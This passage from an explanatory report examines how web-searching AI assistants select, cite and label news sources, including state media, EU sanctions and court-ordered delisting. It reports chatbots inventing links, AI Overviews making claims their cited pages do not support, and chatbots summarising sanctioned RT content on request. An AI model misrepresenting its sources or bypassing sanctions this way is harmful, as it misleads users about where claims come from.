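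For each citation, OpenAI supplies the page's address and title, and the start and end of the text it supports. An independent tester's notes, *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, also describe how to extract the model's search query. Removing the cited pages from OpenAI's full list of pages consulted leaves a rough list of the discarded ones.

Developers can log the location they specify for a search, but the log doesn't prove that the search used it. With Perplexity, for example, the specified location appears to make no difference.

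Gemini's links are harder to use. In Google's sample record, each source has a redirect address on Google's site, with only a name such as "aljazeera.com" as its title. A person can click the link to reach the article, but Suzgun and colleagues report that a program can't work out the destination, so they couldn't analyse Gemini's sources in as much detail as the other chatbots'. Researchers can count outlets from the site names, but they can't tell from them whether a newspaper's page is its own investigation or a reprint of the ministry's statement.

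Users of the finished products may see less than developers do. In 2025 Maristany de las Casas found that Gemini had no separate overview of its sources, unlike ChatGPT and Grok, and didn't always link to the sources it mentioned.

Citing sources more often also does not mean that a chatbot is more accurate. Of the six chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of its answers, yet ranked third in accuracy. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and ranked fifth.

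### Whether the cited pages support the answer

A citation helps only if the page exists and contains the claim. In March 2025 Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines* reported that chatbots invented links and cited copied versions of news articles. For the most detailed recent measurement, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending American queries over 40 days and got 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model split the overviews into single factual claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages its overview cited.

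| Result of the comparison | Share of 98,020 claims |
| --- | --- |
| A cited page states the claim | 84.6% |
| The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |

The last three rows total 11.0% before rounding, or about one claim in nine. One contradicted claim, in an overview, was that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. According to a page the overview cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

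The true rate may be lower because the researchers didn't collect text from Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms, which overviews often cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers saved them. The program seems reliable, since human reviewers disagreed with only two of 100 sampled verdicts, both of which had rated a claim as better supported than it was.

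Google told NPR that overviews sometimes draw on several pages and on related searches that run in the background. Drawing on several pages can't explain the result, because Xu and colleagues checked each claim against every cited page. The background searches might explain it, but readers still can't check a claim if the overview doesn't cite the page it came from.

Oumi, an AI company, found that about half of AI Overviews contained facts that their cited sources didn't support. This is compatible with the much lower rate per claim, since Xu and colleagues found at least one unsupported claim in 58% of overviews, which contained about 13 claims each. If one claim in nine were unsupported at random, only about 22% of overviews that long would have no unsupported claims. The actual share was 42%, so unsupported claims cluster in particular answers. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI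 Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, even though accuracy improved.

An answer can be well supported by its citations and still inherit their slant, so support has to be measured separately from the balance of sources. The Ankara answer would get a perfect score for citation support, because state-controlled outlet 1 does report that the ministry blames a release of gas. Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.045) between the credibility of an overview's sources and how well those sources supported its claims.

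Ordinary search results aren't a substitute for a record of the sources an AI overview used. On average, 29.8% of the sites an overview cited were missing from the first page of results for the same query. A researcher who checked only that page for signs of delisting would miss some of the overview's sources.

### Notices of legal removals

Google has long placed a notice at the bottom of some results pages when it removes a result because of a legal demand. The notice often links to Lumen, a public archive of such demands, where a reader may be able to find out who asked for the removal. A much less informative Google notice has appeared in Europe on most searches for a person's name, warning that privacy law may have affected the results, whether or not Google had removed anything. Bing has used removal notices too.

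These notices appear on the results page, which an assistant replaces with its own text. None of Google's nine fields is named for removals, so a developer who uses them has no obvious way to pass a notice on. Users might see a notice if they open the Bing link that Microsoft supplies.

Many people don't click through to the sources behind an AI answer. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 33%. Kerche and colleagues also expect assistant users to click fewer links and often not to see which sources informed an answer. This evidence is about clicking in general, not removal notices, but it suggests that a notice needs to be in the answer itself. For the Ankara user, the assistant could add "The search provider removed two results in Turkey under a court order."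 The user still wouldn't know what the reports said, but would have a reason to look for them from elsewhere.

### Warnings that reliable pages are scarce

Between 2020 and 2022, Google introduced banners for searches with few good matches, quickly changing results, or results that might not be reliable. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested 1.4 million queries taken from social media and saw a banner on about 1% of them. The reliability warning was especially rare, appeared for some queries but not for nearly identical ones, and stopped appearing in August 2024. The researchers' own program found dozens of times as many low-quality data voids as Google had marked.

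Google deals with the problem partly by not showing AI Overviews for some queries. It says it shows them where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses" (quoted by Xu and colleagues). Xu and colleagues found overviews on 7.5% of political queries, compared with 13.7% of all queries. Users sometimes see a message that an overview isn't available, but the wording recorded in the study gives no reason, so users can't tell whether sources were scarce, the subject was sensitive or something had broken.

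A chatbot can write its own warning, which would be most useful when good sources are hard to find, because a working paper by Morgan Wack, described by NPR, found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are sparse. Wack told NPR that a caveat does little good if the reader has to scroll past several repetitions of the falsehood to reach it. Mike Caulfield, who researches digital literacy, recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, and says the second answer is usually better. His claim rests on experience rather than a controlled test, and a second look at the same filtered results wouldn't recover a page missing from them.

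A scarcity warning would be accurate and helpful for the London user on the first day after the fire, when the only English coverage might be two agency dispatches. It would probably never appear in Ankara, because the search there returns a full set of reports from large, well-known outlets, and a program that checks for too few or low-quality results would not flag them.

### Labels of an outlet's ownership

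Web search engines have mostly left readers to look up who owns a site. Google has offered a menu beside each result with background on the site, often from Wikipedia, but the reader has to open it. In 2018, YouTube, which Google owns, began placing notices under videos from government-funded outlets.

Such notices can work if people see them. In *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation* (2020), Nassetta and Gross showed people a misleading RT video about American elections. A label reduced the video's effect on their beliefs only when it was prominent enough to notice. A small icon beside a chatbot's citation may therefore have very little effect.

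Assistants occasionally state a source's ownership in the answer, as ChatGPT did when it traced the Taiwanese petition figures to Chinese state media. More often they leave it out, even for Pravda links. Maristany de las Casas recommends that companies label the origin, ownership and background of the state sources they cite, using a shared list. Labels might help the model as well as the reader. NPR found state-aligned sources more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a false claim than in those where it succeeded. The model might treat a page more cautiously if it came with a label, though NPR didn't test this.

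Someone has to decide how to label each outlet. State Media Monitor, the database behind several of the audits, assigns an outlet one of seven levels based on its funding, its ownership and management, and who controls its editorial line. Li and colleagues reduced the seven levels to two for their audit of web data.

| Level | What the government controls | Label used by Li and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
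| State Controlled | Funding, management and editorial line | Controlled |
| Captured Public | Management and editorial line | Controlled |
| Captured Private | Editorial line of a privately owned outlet | Controlled |
| Independent State Funded and Managed | Funding and management | Independent |
| Independent State Funded | Funding | Independent |
| Independent State Managed | Management | Independent |
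| Independent Public | None of the three | Independent |

China's Xinhua is at the top of this scale and South Korea's Yonhap news agency is at the bottom. Al Jazeera is rated State Controlled, so Google's sample record happens to include a source that would need a label.

The two-way version is easier to read but hides large differences. It gives the same label to every English-language page from Russian and South African state media, and to 85.5% of those from Spanish state media. A reader who saw "state-controlled" beside both a Spanish broadcaster and RT might reasonably conclude that the two were equally unreliable, or that the label meant nothing. Showing the level, with a few words on what the government controls, would avoid this.

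Labels also go out of date. State Media Monitor's 2025 reclassification of the US Agency for Global Media moved about nine million English pages in Li and colleagues' dataset from independent to controlled, although their text had not changed. A Voice of America report from 2015 now has a label based on its parent agency's status in 2025. A better label would give the rating from the year of publication, and the current rating if it differs. Hungarian state media pages may soon need both ratings too. Li and colleagues count all of them as controlled, but the government that controlled them lost power in April 2026.

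Other errors come from matching ratings to websites. Li and colleagues had a language model suggest web addresses for each company's outlets, then checked them by hand and ended up with 1,183 addresses. Some outlets still have no rating, including those behind about 90% of Cambodia's English-language state media pages. An assistant should show these as "not rated", because a reader may think a missing label means the outlet is independent. A label tied to a web address will also miss an RT article that another site has republished. For its comparison, NPR combined State Media Monitor with lists from several other organizations. This should catch more of these sites, but it mixes definitions of state influence.

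### The EU's designation of ChatGPT

Companies have mostly decided for themselves what to record and disclose, but in the EU that is starting to change for ChatGPT. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* (August 31, 2026) announces that ChatGPT is now a "very large online search engine" under the EU's main law on online platforms. The category covers search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI declared more than three times that number, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). In its full press release, the Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer users' questions by searching the web.

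OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules. It must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" that its service and algorithms create, including risks to elections, public security and fundamental rights, which under the Act include media freedom and pluralism. Heavy reliance on one government's outlets could therefore belong in the assessment, particularly before an election. OpenAI might also have to address evidence like the Latvian audit, in which about a third of the Russian-language answers cited hostile states' sources. But the Commission's announcement doesn't mention state media or delisting, and the Act doesn't limit how slanted an assistant's sources may be.

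The announcement doesn't mention researchers' access to data either. Article 40 of the Act requires very large services to provide unpublished data on request to researchers approved by a national regulator to study systemic risks in the EU. In 2023 the European Audiovisual Observatory described the Commission's plans for a common procedure, which came into force in October 2025. Under the Act, OpenAI's service is established in Ireland, so requests about ChatGPT would go through the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

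Maristany de las Casas wrote in 2025 that limited access to data made it impossible to tell whether LLM grooming was happening on a large scale. A researcher could now request the queries, settings and returned pages behind a sample of ChatGPT's answers in Latvian and Russian, and check whether the state-controlled sources came from the search or from the model's selection. OpenAI could object that the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The researcher also won't get a list of discarded pages if OpenAI doesn't keep one, or removal notices if its search providers don't send them.

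The Commission also gains the power to investigate how ChatGPT and "any related system" work. That phrase might cover the search providers that supply ChatGPT's results, although the Commission hasn't said so. The Commission's powers and the researchers' rights both concern risks within the EU. A researcher could use those rights to study what ChatGPT shows Turkish speakers in Berlin, but probably not what it shows the user in Ankara.

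## Widening the range of sources, or blocking some of them

A provenance record or a label can warn the user in Ankara that an answer about the Akdere fire relies on state-controlled outlets, but neither can recover the two reports that the court delisted. To find those, the assistant has to search in more languages or from more countries and combine the results. Developers can also block outlets they distrust, and in the EU, sanctions on Russian media may already require them to block some.

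### Searching in several languages and markets

The assistant first translates its query and runs a separate search in each language, with the market set to Turkey for Turkish, the UK for English, and Germany for German. It can also send the Turkish query from a server in London with the market set to the UK. This search is the most likely to return the delisted reports, because they are in Turkish and are missing only in Turkey. Searching in three languages from two countries each takes six times as many searches.

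Letting a single search return pages in any language takes less work but does little to widen the range of sources. *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task* (2025) describes a test on Wikipedia in which the retriever could return pages in any of the languages studied. For English questions, only 1.1% of the pages it returned were in another language. For German questions, 86% were in German, 10% in English and 3% in other languages.

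Searching in the languages of both sides can also produce more balanced material. Li and colleagues extracted facts from Russian and Ukrainian state-controlled media and grouped them by topic. More than 1,100 of the 1,476 topics in English contained only facts from Russian outlets, while 236 of the 247 topics in Russian and Ukrainian contained facts from both sides. Broader topics in the Russian and Ukrainian set may explain part of the difference, but an assistant searching for Ukraine's account of an event will probably find more of it in Ukrainian.

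Searching sources in more languages also turns up more contradictions. *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes training models to reduce the bias and conflict that arise when they search a multilingual collection. That makes sense for general-knowledge questions, but when two countries' newspapers disagree about who started a battle, the user may need to know that they disagree.

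### Merging the ranked lists

The assistant now has several ranked lists and room for perhaps ten pages. A common way to combine them is reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each page by its position in each list:

score(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rankᵢ(d))

Here rankᵢ(d) is the position of page d in list i, and the sum covers every list that contains the page. The constant k reduces the advantage of the top few positions, and *MTRACE* (2025) sets it to 60. Because the method uses only positions, it works even when the lists come from search tools that score pages on different scales.

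With k at 60, a page scores 1/61 (0.0164) for first place in a list and 1/70 (0.0143) for tenth. A page in two lists therefore outranks any page in only one. But searches in different languages rarely return the same page, so the merged list is mostly the first page from each list, then the second from each, and so on.

Suppose that a few weeks after the fire, a search in Turkish from Ankara returns ten reports from Turkish outlets. Six are from state-controlled outlets, ranked first to fourth, sixth and eighth, and the other four are from independent outlets. Searches in English and German each return ten reports from foreign outlets. The assistant merges the three lists, settles ties in favour of the question's language and keeps the top ten, which gives it four Turkish reports, three English and three German.

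| | Turkish search alone | Three lists merged | Merged, then limited by owner | Limited by owner, then merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-controlled Turkish reports | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Independent Turkish reports | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Foreign reports | 0 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| State-controlled share | 60% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Domestic share | 100% | 40% | 20% | 40% |

Merging lowers the state-controlled share from 60% to 40% and the domestic share from 100% to 40%. It also removes all four independent Turkish reports, because they ranked below the state-controlled ones. An auditor who tracked only the state-controlled share would record an improvement, even though the assistant had lost the work of the reporters most likely to know about the inspector's warning. The six foreign reports may not make up for this loss. If they all reword one agency dispatch that quotes the ministry, the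 ministry's account could take up as much room as before.

Existing tests of language bias wouldn't detect this. *Language Fairness in Multilingual Information Retrieval* (2024) measures whether documents in different languages rank equally well, and *Language Bias in Information Retrieval* (2025) measures whether the same question produces the same ranking in every language. The merged list ranks documents in the three languages almost equally well, and if every user received it, the rankings would match perfectly.

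Small changes to the formula can also undo the merging. *Language-Routed RAG and Direct Option Scoring for Multilingual Financial QA* (2026) describes a system that gives language-specific indexes twice the weight of one that covers all languages, which may be sensible for financial exam questions. In the Akdere example, if the Turkish list had double weight, the tenth Turkish report would score 2/70, or 0.029, while the first English report would still score 0.016. All ten Turkish reports would outrank every foreign one, and the user would get the original list back.

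### Limiting any one owner's share

The last two columns of the table add a limit of two reports per owner, with all of a government's outlets counted as one owner, as Carragher and Carley do when they measure media concentration. The result depends on whether the assistant applies this limit before or after it merges the lists. If it merges the lists first and then removes the extra state-controlled reports, foreign reports fill the empty places. If it applies the limit to the Turkish list first, two independent Turkish reports move up and stay in the merged list.

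Limiting sources by owner requires a reliable record of who owns each outlet. Carragher and Carley have compiled owners for 9,761 outlets from Wikipedia and Wikidata. Their labels match an independent directory of American newspapers 73.5% of the time, or 93.6% if the previous owner also counts as a match. Many of the mismatches therefore come from recent sales.

Ownership is also an imperfect guide to control. By Carragher and Carley's measure, the British news market is more concentrated than the Turkish one, because the BBC alone has 40% of visits to British outlets with a known owner. A limit per owner could therefore restrict the BBC but allow the full quota to each of several Turkish owners who all depended on government contracts, unless someone had rated their outlets as state-controlled.

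### Translating pages and adding an outside collection

The assistant can translate the pages it has chosen before the model reads them. This should help the London user, since models are more likely to overlook a foreign-language report than an English one. For other users, Park and Lee's results suggest translating each page into the language of the question rather than into English.

Translation adds cost, can introduce errors, and may hide clues about a page's origin. The translation prompt in *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task* includes an instruction to write like a native speaker. A ministry's stiff official phrases might then come out as ordinary journalistic English, making them harder for a reader, and perhaps for the model, to recognize.

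A developer can also add a reference collection that doesn't pass through the local search provider. Wikipedia is the obvious choice, and retrieving from it usually raised models' agreement with Wikipedia's own list of disputed territories. The developer should keep a copy rather than rely on a search engine to find the pages, since Bing once hid five entire editions of Wikipedia from users in China. But Wikipedia would probably have little about recent local events, such as a fire in a small coal town.

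Some of OpenAI's partners supply their articles directly. These articles would be more current, and a court order against a search engine wouldn't remove them, but few of those partners are likely to have sent a reporter to Akdere.

### When fewer local sources is a loss

Whether a lower domestic share is good or bad depends on the local press. If the same fire happened in a country with a free press and ten independent local newsrooms covered it, merging would replace six of their reports with foreign ones, mostly written by people who had never been to the town. The assistants that Kerche and colleagues tested in Latin America already showed local users less domestic news than search engines did, and merging would widen that gap.

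A government with great influence over the press may still not dominate local search results. In the Hungarian audit, the independent sites Telex and 24.hu were the most-cited newsrooms for questions in Hungarian. Adding English and German results would have displaced some of their reporting. In China, by contrast, a soft-censored search on Bing or Baidu returns only approved sites, so adding foreign results would displace little independent local reporting.

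A developer could widen the search only when the local results look one-sided, for example when state-controlled outlets supply more than half of them. This rule would leave results from the ten independent newsrooms unchanged and add foreign results in Ankara. It would fail in Russia wherever private sites follow the official line to stay within the law, since a list of state-controlled outlets doesn't include them. The developer would also have to keep its ratings of outlets up to date, as Hungary's change of government shows.

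Another option is to keep all ten local reports and add ten foreign ones. In the Akdere example, this cuts the state-controlled share from 60% to 30% and keeps every independent Turkish report. The model has to process twice as much text, which costs more, and it may overlook foreign reports in the middle of a long list.

### Balancing positions, and false balance

Limits on owners and languages balance the sources, but the positions those sources take may still be lopsided. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to balance the positions directly. For 210 controversial questions on which both sides have real arguments, they added truthful but one-sided documents to the collection the models searched. When the added documents made up an average of 18.9% of those on a topic, the answers of all four models shifted towards the side those documents favoured.

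The researchers then put a small program between the retriever and the model. It sorts the retrieved documents by their stance on the proposition, passes on two supporting, two opposing and one neutral, and adds an instruction to avoid bias. A separate model scored each answer as +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The program moved the average score closer to zero by 0.106 to 0.350 across eight combinations of dose and direction, and the improvement was statistically significant in six. Sorting 20 documents took about 1.5% as long as generating the answer on a graphics processor, and 16% as long on an ordinary processor.

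Yang and colleagues point out that varied content can still be unbalanced. A search tool that avoided repetition could return four state-controlled reports, on the rescue, the geology, the compensation and the minister's visit, none of which mentions an inspector. The sorting program also needs documents from both sides, so neither a quota nor an instruction to be fair can balance the results if a court has had every opposing report delisted.

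A quota suits questions about values or policy, but it is risky for questions of fact, such as whether an inspector warned about the ventilation at Akdere. Suppose two newspapers have printed the inspector's letter and two state-controlled outlets repeat the ministry's denial. An answer that gives each side equal room creates false balance by making the denial look as well supported as the letter.

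The British think tank Demos found a severe form of this in its audit of stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. In one story, the foundation claimed that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. Carl Miller of Demos told Euronews that models treated such claims as "legitimate parts of a debate". GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the foundation's own articles as evidence for the claim about soldiers' bodies. OpenAI replied that this model had been available only to developers and was now retired.

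A person familiar with Anthropic told Euronews that Claude is designed to present a wide range of perspectives. That is a reasonable aim for a question about tax policy, but an assistant shouldn't treat an invented atrocity as a perspective. In factual disputes, explaining the evidence for each claim would be safer. The Ankara user would then learn that the newspapers have a letter and the ministry has only a statement.

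### The case for blocking

Maristany de las Casas recommends that chatbot companies either label Russian state-attributed sources or blacklist them. The companies' shared list would also cover known influence operations. The main advantage of blocking is that it stops these sources before they reach the model, so it doesn't depend on the model identifying a source as state-controlled, which models often fail to do, or on the user noticing a label.

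Blocking is also technically easy. ISD's *Auditing the EU’s ban of Russian state media 3 years on* identifies 58 web domains linked to 26 organizations under EU sanctions. OpenAI lets developers block up to 100 sites, so the whole list would fit.

Chatbots have continued to supply news from outlets under EU sanctions. In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other sanctioned outlets. According to The Insider, a Russian investigative news site, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok produced full summaries with links and word-for-word excerpts, and didn't consistently mention the sanctions. Gemini and Mistral's assistant, Vibe, resisted at first but complied after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that chatbots sometimes produced the summaries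 after opening web pages stating that the outlets were sanctioned.

Reporters Without Borders argues convincingly that Meta AI's refusal proves compliance is possible. But the testers asked for these outlets by name, so the results don't show how often an ordinary user comes across them. Maristany de las Casas found that 11% of answers to neutral questions about the war cited Russian state-attributed sources, which is a more useful figure for estimating ordinary exposure.

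Traffic figures suggest that few people follow the links. Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last three months of 2025, although its figures for individual sites add up to slightly less. RT received 98,400 of these visits and had more than 123 million page views in the same period. The counts cover the whole world, so they don't show how many people in the EU reached a banned site this way. They also leave out anyone who read a summary of an RT article without clicking.

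### What EU law requires of a chatbot

The 2022 ban forbids companies from broadcasting the listed outlets' content or helping others broadcast it, and for search engines that includes linking to it. A chatbot that gives a user in Madrid a link to RT does much the same thing as a search engine, so the ban probably applies. It is less clear whether a company breaks the ban when its chatbot summarizes an RT article in its own words without a link.

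Another part of the sanctions bars companies from making economic resources available to listed people and organizations. Science Feedback's *Sanctioned but Thriving* (2024) reports that in May 2024 the Commission said this covers hosting their content online. A chatbot doesn't host RT's articles the way a social network hosts RT's account, so this rule may not help much either. In October 2025 Maristany de las Casas asked the Commission to explain how the sanctions apply to chatbots' answers.

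Reporters Without Borders wants the Commission to go further by investigating whether OpenAI is meeting its duty to prevent systemic disinformation risks and by opening infringement proceedings over the other chatbots. OpenAI's stricter duties under the Digital Services Act start only in January 2027. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that OpenAI's risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. Independent auditors will have to check OpenAI's compliance. Nonprofits will also have a right to publicly accessible data from ChatGPT's interface, which should make tests like these easier to repeat.

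The Act doesn't list outlets to block, so OpenAI could label RT clearly, count that as reducing a risk under the Act, and still violate the sanctions.

### The case against blocking

A blocklist is another regional filter. If a company applies the EU's list only in the EU, users in Madrid and New York get different answers to the same question, and the user in Madrid may not know why. If it applies the list everywhere, the EU's decision also affects what people in other countries, such as Brazil, can find out.

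Blocking also conflicts with searching from several markets. A search from London could recover the delisted reports for the user in Ankara, but a search from New York would also return RT to the user in Madrid. A developer who bypasses Turkey's order but obeys the EU's ban needs a reason for treating them differently. One possible reason is that the EU's ban names its targets in a public law and was a response to an invasion, while the Turkish order in the example protects a ministry from embarrassment. That distinction seems fair, but many governments would reject it, and the developer would have to defend it to them.

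Blocking state outlets also removes evidence of what governments say. A historian who asks how RT explained the invasion of Ukraine in its first week needs RT's own articles. In the test by Reporters Without Borders, supplying them would count as a failure. A company could allow such requests and block the outlets as sources for everything else, but the EU's ban may not permit that exception.

Blocked material also reappears elsewhere. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes a copy of RT's site at an address that RT registered in March 2022, days after the EU banned RT. The copy was still available throughout the EU in April 2026. The Pravda network also republishes articles from TASS, RIA Novosti and RT. Its sites alone could exceed OpenAI's limit of 100 entries, although several share a parent address that a single entry might cover.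 TASS isn't under EU sanctions, so a blocklist that followed the law exactly wouldn't include it.

Some false stories also appear on sites that no blocklist would include. In February 2026, twenty Pravda sites reported that Volodymyr Zelenskyy had told Belgium's prime minister in a call that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". They attributed the story to Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment. DFRLab found no other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reporting the call and concluded that it probably never happened. Blocking all twenty Pravda sites would not have blocked Radio Prima's original article.

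An allowlist, which admits only approved sites, would keep out most copies. A developer could start from the lists of reliable outlets that Ukrainian civil society groups publish. But an allowlist also shuts out new newsrooms until someone adds them, including ones founded by journalists who resigned in protest, such as Telex in Hungary.

### When a government orders a delisting

A company can comply with a delisting order, but it may do so in one product and not in another. DFRLab found that RT and Sputnik were unavailable through Google Search in the EU in April 2026. Google's Gemini still supplied material from sanctioned outlets when testers from Reporters Without Borders persisted. A company can also comply narrowly, by removing only the pages named in the order and only in that country. Microsoft says it keeps its removals in China narrow, but Bing's rule on Xi Jinping's surname is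 broad.

Complying and disclosing the removal is usually better. A one-sentence notice in the answer is easy to add and gives the user a reason to look elsewhere. Some governments may forbid even this notice, or punish the company for it. A company can also resist for a time, as Google did when it kept returning the Smart Voting website after the Moscow court's order in 2021. This is harder for a company with staff or assets in the country.

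The remaining choice is to leave the market. In 2010 Google stopped filtering its search results in mainland China and redirected users to its site in Hong Kong. Google no longer had to censor results for the Chinese government, but most people in China were left with Baidu and other filtered search engines. If an assistant left Turkey, the user in Ankara would lose an answer that is slanted but mentions an alleged warning, and might turn to a source that omits the warning.

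Many assistant developers will never face this choice directly, because the court will send its order to their search provider. They can answer without the removed results, change providers or run a second search from abroad. A Turkish court might treat the second search as evading its order and have the assistant blocked. Telling users that results were removed is less risky, but developers can do so only if the provider reports the removal.
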